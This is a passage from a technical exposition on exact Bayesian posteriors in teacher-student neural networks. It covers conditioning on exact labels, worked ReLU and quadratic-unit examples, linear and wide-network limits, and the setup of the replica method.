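A continuous label takes any given value with probability zero, so the elementary definition of conditional probability, $P(A\cap B)/P(B)$, gives $0/0$. Different ways of approaching the event can then give different answers, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, illustrate it with two independent standard Gaussians, $X_1$ and $X_2$, conditioned on being equal. Conditioning on $X_1-X_2=0$ gives $X_1$ a density proportional to $e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at zero. Conditioning on $X_1/X_2=1$ describes the same event but gives a density proportional to $|x|e^{-x^2}$, which vanishes at zero. The densities differ because of the thickness of a thin layer, as before. Points whose difference is nearly 0 form a strip of constant width around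 the line $X_1=X_2$, while points whose ratio is nearly 1 form a wedge that narrows to nothing at the origin.

In the two-unit example, 0.70 would be correct if we kept every pair of pre-activations within some tiny distance of the matching set, instead of every pair whose output is within some tiny distance of the label. The layer would then have the same thickness everywhere, and the Jacobian would disappear. Trésor and Lukashchuk trace a definition of this kind, based on distance from the set, to Mosegaard and Tarantola. They argue that mathematics alone does not determine which distance to use, so the choice is part of the model.

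In the teacher-student model, the process that generates the labels determines how to condition on an exact label. The label noise has the same variance for all weights, and exact labels are the limit as that variance goes to zero. If we drew many teachers at random and kept those with a label between 1.99 and 2.01, about 62 per cent of those kept would have both units active. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) and *The lion in the attic* (2020) both make the general point that Bayesian inference avoids the paradox because it conditions on the value of a specified random variable, not on an event of probability zero alone. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel had already insisted on an account of how the measurement is carried out, with events of positive probability approximating the one of interest. The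 zero-noise limit meets this requirement.

Changing the units of the label does not change the posterior mean. Recording $\ln y$ instead of $y$ would divide the gradient by $y$, which is constant on the matching set and so cancels between the mean's numerator and denominator.

### A single ReLU unit

Consider one hidden unit with $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, one training input, and pre-activations of variance 1. Let $r$ be the correlation between the training and test pre-activations.

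A label $y>0$ fixes $h=y$, so no integral over $h$ remains. The test pre-activation is then Gaussian with mean $ry$ and variance $1-r^2$, and the prediction is the average of ReLU over that distribution. For $r=0.6$ and $y=1$, the prediction is about 0.70, compared with 0.40 before training.

A label of 0 removes no dimension, because every $h\le0$ produces it. The co-area formula does not apply, since the gradient of ReLU is zero on the whole half-line. As the noise variance $\Delta$ goes to zero, the likelihood grows like $1/\sqrt\Delta$ at every $h\le0$, while the total contribution of positive $h$ stays finite, so the posterior concentrates on $h\le0$. This event has prior probability $1/2$, so ordinary conditioning works.

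To find the prediction, write $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and use Gaussian integration by parts, $\mathbb E[h_0\,g(h_0,h)]=\mathbb E[\partial g/\partial h_0]+r\,\mathbb E[\partial g/\partial h]$. With $g=\mathbf 1[h_0>0]\,\mathbf 1[h\le0]$, the first derivative is a delta function at $h_0=0$ and the second is a negative delta function at $h=0$. Each pre-activation has density $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ at zero, and given that one is zero, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. Therefore

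$$\mathbb E\big[h_0\,\mathbf 1[h_0>0]\,\mathbf 1[h\le0]\big]=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}-\frac{r}{2\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

and dividing by the probability $1/2$ gives

$$\hat f(x_0)=\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This is the prior average, 0.40, when $r=0$. When $r=1$ it is zero, because the test input repeats the training input. When $r=-1$ it doubles to 0.80, because the test pre-activation is the negative of the training pre-activation and cannot be below zero.

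The prediction jumps at $y=0$. For $r=0.6$, it is about 0.32 when the label is barely above zero, because $h$ is then almost exactly zero, but 0.16 when the label is exactly zero, because $h$ is then typically well below zero.

Each positive label gives a linear equation for the weights, and each zero label gives an inequality. For random Gaussian inputs, about half of the labels are positive, so it takes about $2d$ examples to get the $d$ equations that determine the teacher completely. With fewer examples, the student must average over a Gaussian cut off by one inequality per zero label.

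### Two quadratic units and two labels

Now let $f=h_1^2+h_2^2$, with two training inputs whose pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. There are four training pre-activations. Group them by input into two vectors in the plane, $a=(h_{11},h_{21})$ and $b=(h_{12},h_{22})$. Their prior density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|a|^2+|b|^2-2\rho\,a\cdot b}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

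The labels require $|a|^2=y_1$ and $|b|^2=y_2$, so each vector lies on a circle around the origin. The gradient of $f$ has length $2\sqrt y$ everywhere on its circle, so the Jacobian is constant and cancels. Two angles remain, but rotating both vectors together changes neither the density nor the prediction, which leaves only the angle $\varphi$ between them. Since $a\cdot b=\sqrt{y_1y_2}\cos\varphi$ and the lengths are fixed, its density is

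$$p(\varphi\mid y_1,y_2)=\frac{e^{\kappa\cos\varphi}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\rho\sqrt{y_1y_2}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is the von Mises distribution, the usual analogue of a Gaussian on a circle. The modified Bessel functions are $I_j(\kappa)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi e^{\kappa\cos\varphi}\cos(j\varphi)\,d\varphi$, so the average cosine is $I_1(\kappa)/I_0(\kappa)$. It is zero when $\kappa=0$ and approaches 1 as $\kappa$ grows. The normalising constant of the posterior is also explicit:

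$$Z(\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{4(1-\rho^2)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{y_1+y_2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right)I_0(\kappa).$$

For the prediction, let $(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=c^\top C^{-1}$ be the coefficients that give the conditional mean of a test pre-activation, and let $s^2$ be its conditional variance. The two test pre-activations have the mean vector $\alpha_1a+\alpha_2b$, and each adds $s^2$ to the expected sum of squares. Hence

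$$\hat f(x_0)=\alpha_1^2y_1+\alpha_2^2y_2+2\alpha_1\alpha_2\sqrt{y_1y_2}\,\frac{I_1(\kappa)}{I_0(\kappa)}+2s^2.$$

Take $\rho=0.5$, $y_1=y_2=4$, and a test input whose correlation with each training input is 0.6. Then $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.4$, $s^2=0.52$ and $\kappa=8/3$. The average cosine is 0.782, and the prediction is

$$0.64+0.64+1.28\times0.782+1.04\approx3.32.$$

A Gaussian process with the same mean and covariance makes a slightly different prediction. It treats the outputs as jointly Gaussian, which leads to the best prediction that is linear in the labels. Each output has mean 2 and variance 4, and two outputs whose pre-activations have correlation $\rho$ have covariance $4\rho^2$. The covariance is therefore 1 between the two training outputs and 1.44 between each of them and the test output. The linear prediction is

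$$2+0.288\,(y_1-2)+0.288\,(y_2-2)\approx3.15.$$

The two predictions differ only in their estimate of $a\cdot b$, because every other term in the exact prediction is already linear in the labels. The best linear estimate of $a\cdot b$ is $1+0.4(y_1-2)+0.4(y_2-2)=2.6$, while the exact posterior average is $4\times0.782=3.13$. Multiplying this gap by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2=0.32$ gives the difference of 0.17 between the predictions. When both labels are large, both vectors are long, and the prior correlation makes it unlikely that they point in different directions. The linear formula does not capture this, because it depends only on the sum of the labels. For labels of 8 and 0, it still predicts 3.15, but the exact prediction drops to 2.32 because the second vector has zero length and $a\cdot b$ must be zero.

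On average, the exact calculation improves the prediction only slightly here. For these inputs, the linear prediction has a mean square error of 3.17, compared with 4 for a student without data. The exact and linear predictions differ by 0.32 times the difference between their estimates of $a\cdot b$. The mean square of the difference between the estimates cannot exceed 0.9, the variance in $a\cdot b$ that the linear estimate leaves unexplained. The exact posterior mean therefore lowers the error by at most $0.32^2\times0.9\approx0.09$, or about 3 per cent. Most of the error comes from the part of the test input that two training inputs cannot predict.

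### More quadratic units and more labels

The same argument works for $k$ units with $f=\sum_ih_i^2$. Let $h_\mu$ be the vector of the $k$ pre-activations on input $\mu$, and let $Q$ be the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $Q_{\mu\nu}=h_\mu\cdot h_\nu$. The labels are the diagonal entries of $Q$, and the expected test output is $c^\top C^{-1}QC^{-1}c+ks^2$, so the student needs only the posterior average of $Q$. If the units have different readout weights, the inner products include those weights.

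For two labels, one angle is enough whatever the value of $k$. There are more directions in which the vectors can differ, however, and the average cosine becomes $I_{k/2}(\kappa)/I_{k/2-1}(\kappa)$. For $n$ labels and $k\ge n$, the prior density of $Q$ is the Wishart density,

$$p(Q)\propto(\det Q)^{(k-n-1)/2}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}Q)\Big),$$

on matrices without negative eigenvalues. Fixing the diagonal leaves $n(n-1)/2$ variables. With 100 units and 100 images this means 4,950 dimensions, half of what the labels alone left, but still far too many for direct numerical integration.

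As $k$ grows with $n$ fixed, the sum of many independent squares becomes Gaussian, so the optimal prediction should approach the linear one. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that if the prior converges to a Gaussian process, the posterior converges to that process's posterior, provided that the likelihood is continuous and bounded. This covers any fixed positive noise level, but exact labels need a separate argument because their likelihood is a delta function.

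If $k=2$ and $n$ grows, each label puts one more vector on a circle. With $\theta_\mu$ the angle of the vector $h_\mu$, the posterior is

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{\mu<\nu}(C^{-1})_{\mu\nu}\sqrt{y_\mu y_\nu}\,\cos(\theta_\mu-\theta_\nu)\Big).$$

For three labels, we can fix one angle by rotation and integrate another into a Bessel function, which leaves a single numerical integral. This does not work for many labels. Navarro, Frellsen and Turner (2016), in *The Multivariate Generalised von Mises Distribution*, study the broader family of distributions obtained by restricting a Gaussian to many circles at once, and report that its normalising constant has no closed form. Each angle has a simple distribution given all the others, so they can sample the angles one at a time, but they note that this becomes less effective as the angles become more numerous and more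 strongly correlated.

Physicists call a system of interacting unit vectors in the plane an XY model. *The planted XY model* (2022) analyzes a version in which the task is to recover hidden angles from measurements of their differences. The quadratic network has the same kind of variables, but its interactions come from the inverse Gram matrix and the labels, so results for the XY model do not apply to it directly.

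### Activation patterns in ReLU networks

ReLU networks lack this rotational symmetry, but they are linear once we know which units are active on which inputs. The signs of the $kn$ training pre-activations form an activation pattern. Within one pattern, the label equations become

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i\ \text{active on}\ \mu}v_i\,h_{i\mu}=y_\mu,$$

and the Jacobian is constant. The posterior mean is therefore a sum over patterns, in which each term requires integrals of a Gaussian over a region with flat faces. The two-unit example above had three such regions.

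Zeng and Van den Broeck (2023) derive the corresponding sum for the weights in *Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Their simplest case is $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $x=1$ and a uniform posterior on $-3\le w\le3$. Negative weights contribute zero to the mean of $f$, and positive weights contribute $\int_0^3w/6\,dw=0.75$. They reject this procedure as brute-force enumeration because it can produce $2^R$ terms with $R$ ReLU activations.

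With $kn$ pre-activations there are up to $2^{kn}$ patterns. Two units and two inputs give 16. Three units and 20 inputs give $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, which would take 36 years on a computer handling a billion patterns per second. Ten units and ten inputs give $2^{100}$, which would take about 40 trillion years at the same speed.

The labels rule out too few patterns. If all readout weights are positive, a label of 0 means that every unit is inactive, so only one pattern is possible for that input. A positive label rules out only that pattern, leaving $2^k-1$. For three units and 20 positive labels, the count falls from $8^{20}$ to $7^{20}$, a factor of about 14. If the readout weights are also equal, we can treat patterns that differ only by exchanging units as one, which reduces the count by at most another factor of 6.

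A low input dimension helps more. When $n>d$, one unit cannot produce all $2^n$ sign patterns, because each training input defines a plane through the origin of weight space, and these planes cut the space into a limited number of regions. *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) gives the bound

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{j}$$

on the number of patterns for one unit, where $r$ is the rank of the input data. Three inputs in two dimensions, for example, allow 6 patterns instead of 8, as *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) illustrates. For fixed $r$ the bound grows only polynomially with $n$, but each hidden unit multiplies the total by the same factor. With 20 inputs in five dimensions, one unit has at most 10,072 patterns and three units have about $10^{12}$. When $n\le d$ and the inputs are linearly independent, the bound equals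 $2^n$ and there is no saving.

Even a single term can be hard to compute. The basic integral is an orthant probability, the chance that every coordinate of a Gaussian vector has a prescribed sign. For two pre-activations with correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are negative is $\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$. *On the connection between orthant probabilities and the first passage time problem* (2021) reports that closed forms exist in two and three dimensions, but beyond that only in special cases. The computation required by one exact decomposition grows factorially with dimension, according to *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014). The method in *Calculation of orthant probabilities by the holonomic gradient method* (2012) solves differential equations whose number of independent solutions doubles with each added dimension. Zeng and Van den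 Broeck point out that integration over such regions in arbitrary dimension is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This worst-case result does not rule out good approximations for typical data.

As a compromise, their own method samples most of the weights and integrates exactly over the small remaining subset, usually in one of the last two hidden layers. The integration is exact only for a simplified posterior, in which they replace the distribution of the remaining weights with a uniform one.

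Sampling all the parameters avoids the enumeration but works poorly with exact labels. Hron and colleagues drew networks from the prior and accepted each with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which produces independent samples from the true posterior. On a small dataset with noise variance 0.01, they accepted between 3,187 and 8,596 of 2 million proposals, depending on the width. For small $\Delta$ the acceptance rate is proportional to $\Delta^{n/2}$, so reducing the noise variance a hundredfold divides the rate by $10^n$, and with exact nonzero labels the method accepts no proposals.

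Random walks also slow down as the noise shrinks. Au, Graham and Thiery (2020), in *Manifold lifting*, show that a standard random walk must take steps no larger than about $\sqrt\Delta$ to stay near the matching set, so crossing the set takes about $1/\Delta$ steps. Methods that use gradients to make long, directed moves need about $1/\sqrt\Delta$ steps. They propose treating the noise values as additional unknowns and moving along the surface on which weights and noise together reproduce the labels. In an example with two parameters and one observation, the acceptance rate of this method stayed constant as the noise vanished. Diaconis and colleagues construct random walks for fixed surfaces, where several coordinates must change together because changing only one may break an equation. They caution that, in most applications, it is an open problem how long such a walk must run before its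 samples are reliable.

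## Which networks allow the integral to be evaluated for a given dataset?

Enumerating activation patterns or integrating over angles is possible only for very small networks. For a dataset of realistic size, theorists can evaluate the integral if the network is infinitely wide or if its activation function is linear. Nonlinear networks whose width is proportional to the number of examples have an approximate solution that closely resembles the linear one. All of these calculations use a fixed dataset rather than averaging over random inputs. Unless stated otherwise, the student also learns the readout weights, which have a standard Gaussian prior.

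### Infinitely wide networks

The kernel $K(h)$, the covariance of the outputs for fixed pre-activations, is an average over the $k$ hidden units. If $k$ goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed, this average converges to its expected value under the prior,

$$\bar K_{\mu\nu}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(h_\mu)\,\sigma(h_\nu)\big],$$

where $h_\mu$ and $h_\nu$ are Gaussian with variances and covariance taken from the Gram matrix $C$. The outputs on any finite set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, so the prior over functions is a Gaussian process. For ReLU, and inputs with $C_{\mu\mu}=1$ and correlation $r$, the kernel is

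$$\bar K(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big[r\,(\pi-\arccos r)+\sqrt{1-r^2}\Big].$$

Let $\bar\kappa$ hold the kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and let $\bar\kappa_0$ be the test input's kernel value with itself. The posterior mean and variance are

$$\hat f(x_0)=\bar\kappa^\top(\bar K+\Delta I)^{-1}y,\qquad V=\bar\kappa_0-\bar\kappa^\top(\bar K+\Delta I)^{-1}\bar\kappa .$$

This is kernel regression, which requires solving $n$ linear equations instead of evaluating an integral. For example, with one exact label $y=1$ and $r=0.6$, the ReLU prediction is $0.339/0.5\approx0.68$, and the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

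The features do not adapt, because the posterior keeps the same kernel as the prior. Training reweights the possible kernels by the likelihood $\mathcal N(y;0,K+\Delta I)$. With $n$ fixed and some label noise, this factor stays bounded as $k$ grows, while the prior probability of a kernel noticeably different from $\bar K$ goes to zero. Each unit contributes only about $1/\sqrt k$ to the output, so a label hardly changes what we know about any one unit. The posterior variance also does not depend on the labels, however surprising they are. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (Lu, 2023) describes this as a shortcoming for modelling.

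### Linear networks of finite width

Now let $\sigma(z)=z$. The network computes a linear function of its input, but its output is a product of weights, so the prior over functions is not Gaussian. With one hidden layer and fixed readout weights, the output is a weighted sum of $k$ independent Gaussian pre-activations. The training outputs are therefore Gaussian with covariance $\lambda C$, where $\lambda=\frac1k\sum_iv_i^2$. The readout weights matter only through their mean square, and the network's output is $\sqrt\lambda$ times a Gaussian process with kernel $C$. The scale $\lambda$ has mean 1, variance $2/k$ and a gamma density,

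$$p(\lambda)=\frac{(k/2)^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2)}\,\lambda^{k/2-1}e^{-k\lambda/2}.$$

Each further layer multiplies the scale by another factor. In a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $k$, the weights $W^{(L)}$ into the top hidden layer affect the output only through the vector $W^{(L)\top}v/\sqrt k$. For fixed $v$, this vector has $k$ independent Gaussian entries with variance $q_L=\frac1k\sum_iv_i^2$. It is therefore $\sqrt{q_L}$ times a new set of standard Gaussian readout weights for a network with one fewer layer. Repeating this step gives $\lambda=q_1q_2\cdots q_L$, where the factors are independent and each is the mean square of $k$ standard Gaussians.

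Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, derived the resulting output distribution for a single input. It is a Bessel function for one hidden layer and, for deeper networks, a Meijer G-function, which belongs to a broad family of special functions. With two hidden units and an input of unit variance, the density is $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}e^{-\sqrt2|f|}$. An output beyond $\pm4$ has probability 0.0035, about 55 times the probability under a Gaussian of the same variance.

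They also solved the ReLU network for a single input. Each unit is active with probability $1/2$, independently of the size of its pre-activation, and a network with $m$ active units has the same output distribution as a linear network with $m$ units. The prior is therefore a mixture of linear-network priors, plus a spike at zero for when no unit is active. With several inputs, a unit can be active on some and inactive on others, so this argument no longer removes the need to track the activation patterns.

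For linear networks, the scale argument covers all inputs at once. With one hidden layer and one output, the normalising constant of the posterior is a single integral, and so is the prediction:

$$Z(\mathcal D)=\int_0^\infty d\lambda\;p(\lambda)\,\mathcal N(y;0,\lambda C+\Delta I),\qquad \hat f(x_0)=\Big\langle c^\top\Big(C+\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1}y\Big\rangle .$$

The average is over the posterior of $\lambda$, whose density is proportional to the integrand of $Z$. For $d=150$ and $k=75$, one variable replaces 11,325 weights. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, here $\Delta/\lambda$. The network averages these regressions, giving more weight to values of $\lambda$ that make the labels likely. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derive this picture in *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian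 neural networks* and note that the averages are hard to analyze exactly at general noise levels, even with one training example. They are still easy to compute numerically because the integrals are over one variable.

Exact labels simplify the result. If $C$ has an inverse, the penalty vanishes and every $\lambda$ gives the same prediction, $c^\top C^{-1}y$. This is the linear function with the smallest weights that fits the data. The scale affects only the posterior variance, $V=\langle\lambda\rangle s^2$, where $s^2=c_0-c^\top C^{-1}c$ as before. Define

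$$\nu=\frac1n\,y^\top C^{-1}y,$$

which is close to 1 when the labels are about as large as the prior with scale 1 predicts. The posterior density of $\lambda$ is proportional to

$$\lambda^{(k-n)/2-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k\lambda}{2}-\frac{n\nu}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

When $n$ and $k$ are both large, with ratio $\alpha=n/k$, this density concentrates at its maximum,

$$\lambda_*=\frac{(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha\nu}}{2}.$$

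For $\alpha=1$ and $\nu=4$ this gives $\lambda_*=2$, so the posterior variance is twice that of an infinitely wide network. In the matched setting the scale has no effect on the average error, because the prediction is the same for every $\lambda$ and the teacher's scale averages 1. The Bayes-optimal error at any width and depth is therefore the average of $s^2$, which is $1-n/d$ for random Gaussian inputs.

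The hidden features do adapt, even though the prediction does not. For one output and exact labels, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's result for the average kernel of the first hidden layer is

$$\Big\langle\frac1k\sum_ih_{i\mu}h_{i\nu}\Big\rangle=C_{\mu\nu}+\frac1k\Big(\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle\,y_\mu y_\nu-C_{\mu\nu}\Big).$$

The labels fix the combination of hidden units that produces the output and leave the other $k-1$ directions as they were under the prior. Each entry changes by only about $1/k$, but the changes are all aligned with the label vector, so their combined effect is of order $n/k$.

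### Deeper linear networks and several outputs

*Bayesian interpolation with deep linear networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) evaluates the exact-label posterior for any depth and layer widths, and for any dataset with linearly independent inputs. It expresses the normalising constant and the posterior variance through Meijer G-functions, which appear because $\lambda$ is a product of independent gamma variables. The posterior mean is again the smallest linear function that fits the data.

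They then let the depth grow. When $L$ and $n$ are both large but $k$ is much larger, the posterior depends on the three numbers only through the effective depth $Ln/k$. There is a simple reason for this combination. Under the prior, $\ln\lambda$ has variance of about $2L/k$, while $n$ labels determine it with variance of about $2/n$. The ratio of the two variances is $Ln/k$, so a large effective depth means that the data outweigh the prior. Hanin and Zlokapa's formula for the scale is

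$$\lambda=\frac{\nu}{1+t},\qquad (1+t)\,e^{(Ln/k)\,t}=\nu .$$

With $\nu=4$, the scale is 1 at effective depth 0, 2.2 at effective depth 1 and 3.2 at effective depth 5, and it approaches 4 as the effective depth grows. In this limit, the network has the same posterior as a shallow network whose prior variance has been tuned to make the labels as likely as possible. The same happens when depth, width and $n$ grow in proportion. Hanin and Zlokapa call this optimal extrapolation and present it as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. With exact labels, however, depth improves only the estimate of the uncertainty, since the posterior mean is the same at every depth.

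With $D$ outputs, the scale becomes a matrix. In *Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks*, Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2025) prove that the outputs are an exact mixture of Gaussians if every hidden layer has more than $D$ units. Each hidden layer contributes one random $D\times D$ Wishart matrix to the mixture. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 99,400 weights, but the formula involves just three symmetric $10\times10$ matrices, or 165 variables. With Gaussian label noise, the posterior is also a mixture of Gaussians, with explicit mixture weights. The matrices couple the outputs, so labels for one output can change the uncertainty about another. The paper gives a similar formula for linear convolutional networks.

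As the width grows with $n$ fixed, the Wishart matrices converge to the identity and the network reduces to the Gaussian process. Bassetti and colleagues also consider a different scaling, which divides the output by a further $\sqrt k$ and the noise variance by $k$. The matrices then converge to values that depend on the inputs and labels. Infinite width therefore keeps the features fixed only under the usual output scaling.

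### Nonlinear networks with width proportional to the number of examples

Pacelli and colleagues extend the single-scale description to nonlinear activations. Take one hidden layer, and let $t_1,\dots,t_n$ be Fourier variables for the training outputs $f_1,\dots,f_n$. Integrating out the readout weights leaves a factor $e^{-q^2/2}$ for each hidden unit, where

$$q=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}t_\mu\,\sigma(h_\mu).$$

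The units are independent under the prior, so $\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm i\,t\cdot f}=\big(\mathbb E\,e^{-q^2/2}\big)^k$ exactly. The approximation is to treat $q$ as Gaussian. If $\sigma$ averages to zero, the variance of $q$ is $t^\top\bar Kt/k$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm i\,t\cdot f}\approx\Big(1+\frac{t^\top\bar K\,t}{k}\Big)^{-k/2}.$$

In a linear network $q$ is Gaussian, and the same formula holds exactly with $C$ in place of $\bar K$. The approximation therefore treats the nonlinear network as $\sqrt\lambda$ times the infinite-width Gaussian process, with the same gamma-distributed $\lambda$. Pacelli and colleagues write the posterior's normalising constant as an integral over the scale and a conjugate variable. The exponent is proportional to $k$, so they evaluate the integral at its saddle point. For exact labels, the scale at the saddle point is again $\lambda_*$, with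 $\nu=\frac1n y^\top\bar K^{-1}y$. Activation functions with a non-zero average, such as ReLU, need a longer formula.

Finite width therefore changes the kernel from $\bar K$ to $\lambda_*\bar K$. With exact labels, this leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies the posterior variance by $\lambda_*$. A single network drawn from the posterior then has a lower expected test error at finite width than at infinite width if $\nu<1$, and a higher one if $\nu>1$. Averaging predictions over the posterior removes this difference. Exact labels from a matched teacher have covariance $\bar K$, so $\nu$ averages exactly 1. Setting $\nu=1$ gives $\lambda_*=1$, which is consistent with matched teachers reducing to linear models when $n$ is proportional to $d$. The rescaling matters for labels unlike typical network outputs, such as image classes coded as 0 and 1.

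Pacelli and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from networks they trained by noisy gradient descent on two classes each from Cifar10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the theory predicts, a narrower prior on the readout weights reduced the test error at every width, and the error depended less on width. Bassetti and colleagues report that a later test found the formula very accurate for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their own exact formula reproduces the saddle-point equations in the linear case.

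The Gaussian step relies on a Breuer–Major theorem, a type of central limit theorem that requires sufficiently weak correlations between the pre-activations on different inputs. The condition depends on the Hermite rank $R$, the smallest $\ell\ge1$ with $\mu_\ell\neq0$. For random Gaussian inputs, $n\,d^{-R/2}$ must stay bounded. Activation functions without a linear part satisfy this when $n$ is proportional to $d$, but ReLU and the error function have $R=1$, so the theorem covers them only for $n$ up to about $\sqrt d$. Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic, because they can derive the result without the theorem for $\sigma(z)=z$ and $\sigma(z)=z+z^2$, with $n$ proportional to $d$.

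The approximation also fails for some values of the Fourier variables. For example, if only one $t_\mu$ is non-zero, $q$ is a multiple of $\sigma(h_\mu)$ and is not Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such cases contribute negligibly. A single scale cannot describe specialisation, in which individual student units align with individual teacher units. Specialisation becomes possible when $n$ grows faster than $d$, and Baglioni, Keup and colleagues expect this regime to be extremely difficult to analyse for non-random data (*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

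For $L$ hidden layers, Pacelli and colleagues apply the Gaussian approximation layer by layer and also neglect correlations between units in the same layer. The result is an integral over $2L$ variables and a recursion for the kernel,

$$K_\ell=\lambda_\ell\,\bar K[K_{\ell-1}],\qquad K_0=C,$$

where $\bar K[\cdot]$ is the infinite-width kernel computed with the matrix in brackets as the covariance of the pre-activations. The rescaling now happens inside a nonlinear function, so width can change the posterior mean even with exact labels.

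Baglioni and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, write that it gave no convincing argument for more than one hidden layer. They replace the two assumptions with the assumption that each layer's random kernel behaves like a Wishart matrix with $k$ degrees of freedom, which would be exact if the activations were Gaussian. This again leaves one scale per layer, because a quadratic form $t^\top Rt$ in a Wishart matrix $R$ is a fixed number times a chi-squared variable. On MNIST, with error-function networks of 200 units per layer, the theory accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in test error across depths and dataset sizes. Agreement was good up to about ten layers and a thousand examples, but worsened when depth and dataset size were both large. Beyond five layers, they observed metastable states in the posterior.

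### Expansions in one over the width

An older approach starts from the Gaussian process and adds corrections in powers of $1/k$. Lu computes the leading correction from the fourth cumulant of the outputs, which measures their departure from a Gaussian. In an example with a cosine activation and one noiseless label, the correction leaves the prediction unchanged but makes the variance depend on the label. For 100 units and a kernel value of 0.6 between the two inputs, a label of 2 raises the variance by 1.2 per cent, and a label of 0 lowers it by 0.4 per cent. If the label is noisy, the correction also changes the prediction.

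In *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2024) study deep networks with the activation $\sigma(z)=z+\psi z^3/(3L)$, where $\psi$ sets the strength of the nonlinearity. Each layer is nearly linear, but the cubic terms add up over $L$ layers. At leading order, the network is equivalent to kernel regression, and the size of the first correction depends on $Ln/k$, as in linear networks. For strongly correlated inputs, the correction shifts the posterior mean even when the labels are exact, as if the network had reweighted each input by its overlap with the main directions of the data. For nearly orthogonal inputs, such as random Gaussian vectors, the first-order posterior is that of a deep linear network on rescaled inputs. The derivation is not rigorous and assumes $n<d$.

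Expansions of this kind fail when $n$ is comparable to $k$. To first order, $\lambda_*$ is $1+\alpha(\nu-1)$, so the small parameter is $n/k$, not $1/k$. For $\nu=4$, $\lambda_*$ and its first-order expansion compare as follows.

| $n/k$ | First-order scale | Saddle-point scale $\lambda_*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

They also underestimate the probability of rare large outputs. At any finite order, the corrected prior is a Gaussian times a polynomial, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that its tails are always thinner than those of the exact prior. Narrow layers are another problem because the fourth cumulant grows with the sum of the reciprocal widths of the hidden layers. A layer of two units adds $1/2$ to that sum however wide the other layers are, and Lu notes that the corrections can't be assumed to be weak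 in such networks.

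## How do the integrals reduce to a few numbers when the network is large?

The formulas of the previous section apply to one fixed dataset and contain its Gram matrix. With random inputs, we can average over datasets instead. In a large network nearly every dataset gives the same error, and a few averages determine it. The derivation is simplest for a single-layer teacher, which has no hidden units and outputs $\sigma(w^0\cdot x/\sqrt d)$. As before, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the weights are independent with mean square 1, and the label noise has variance $\Delta$. The number of examples is $n=\alpha d$. The probability density of a label, given the pre-activation $h$, is

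$$p(y\mid h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\Delta}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-\sigma(h))^2}{2\Delta}\Big).$$

We want to compute the free entropy. For convenience, we divide $\mathbb E\ln Z$ by $d$ here instead of $n$, which multiplies the earlier definition by $\alpha$.

### Copies of the student

Averaging $Z$ would be easier than averaging its logarithm, but the result would describe the wrong datasets. Suppose that $\ln Z$ is Gaussian with mean $dm$ and variance $dv$. A typical dataset then has $\ln Z\approx dm$, but $\ln\mathbb EZ=d(m+v/2)$, because exponentially rare datasets with a huge $Z$ dominate the average. The replica method recovers the average logarithm from powers of $Z$:

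$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac1s\ln\mathbb E Z^s .$$

In the Gaussian example, $\ln\mathbb EZ^s=d(sm+s^2v/2)$. Dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ go to zero gives $dm$, as it should.

For a positive integer $s$, $Z^s$ is a product of $s$ identical integrals, each over its own weight vector. We can read it as $s$ copies of the student with the same training data. The average also runs over the labels, whose density given the inputs is $Z$ itself. Averaging over them therefore means multiplying by one more factor of $Z$ and integrating over $y$. This extra factor represents the teacher, which gets the index 0:

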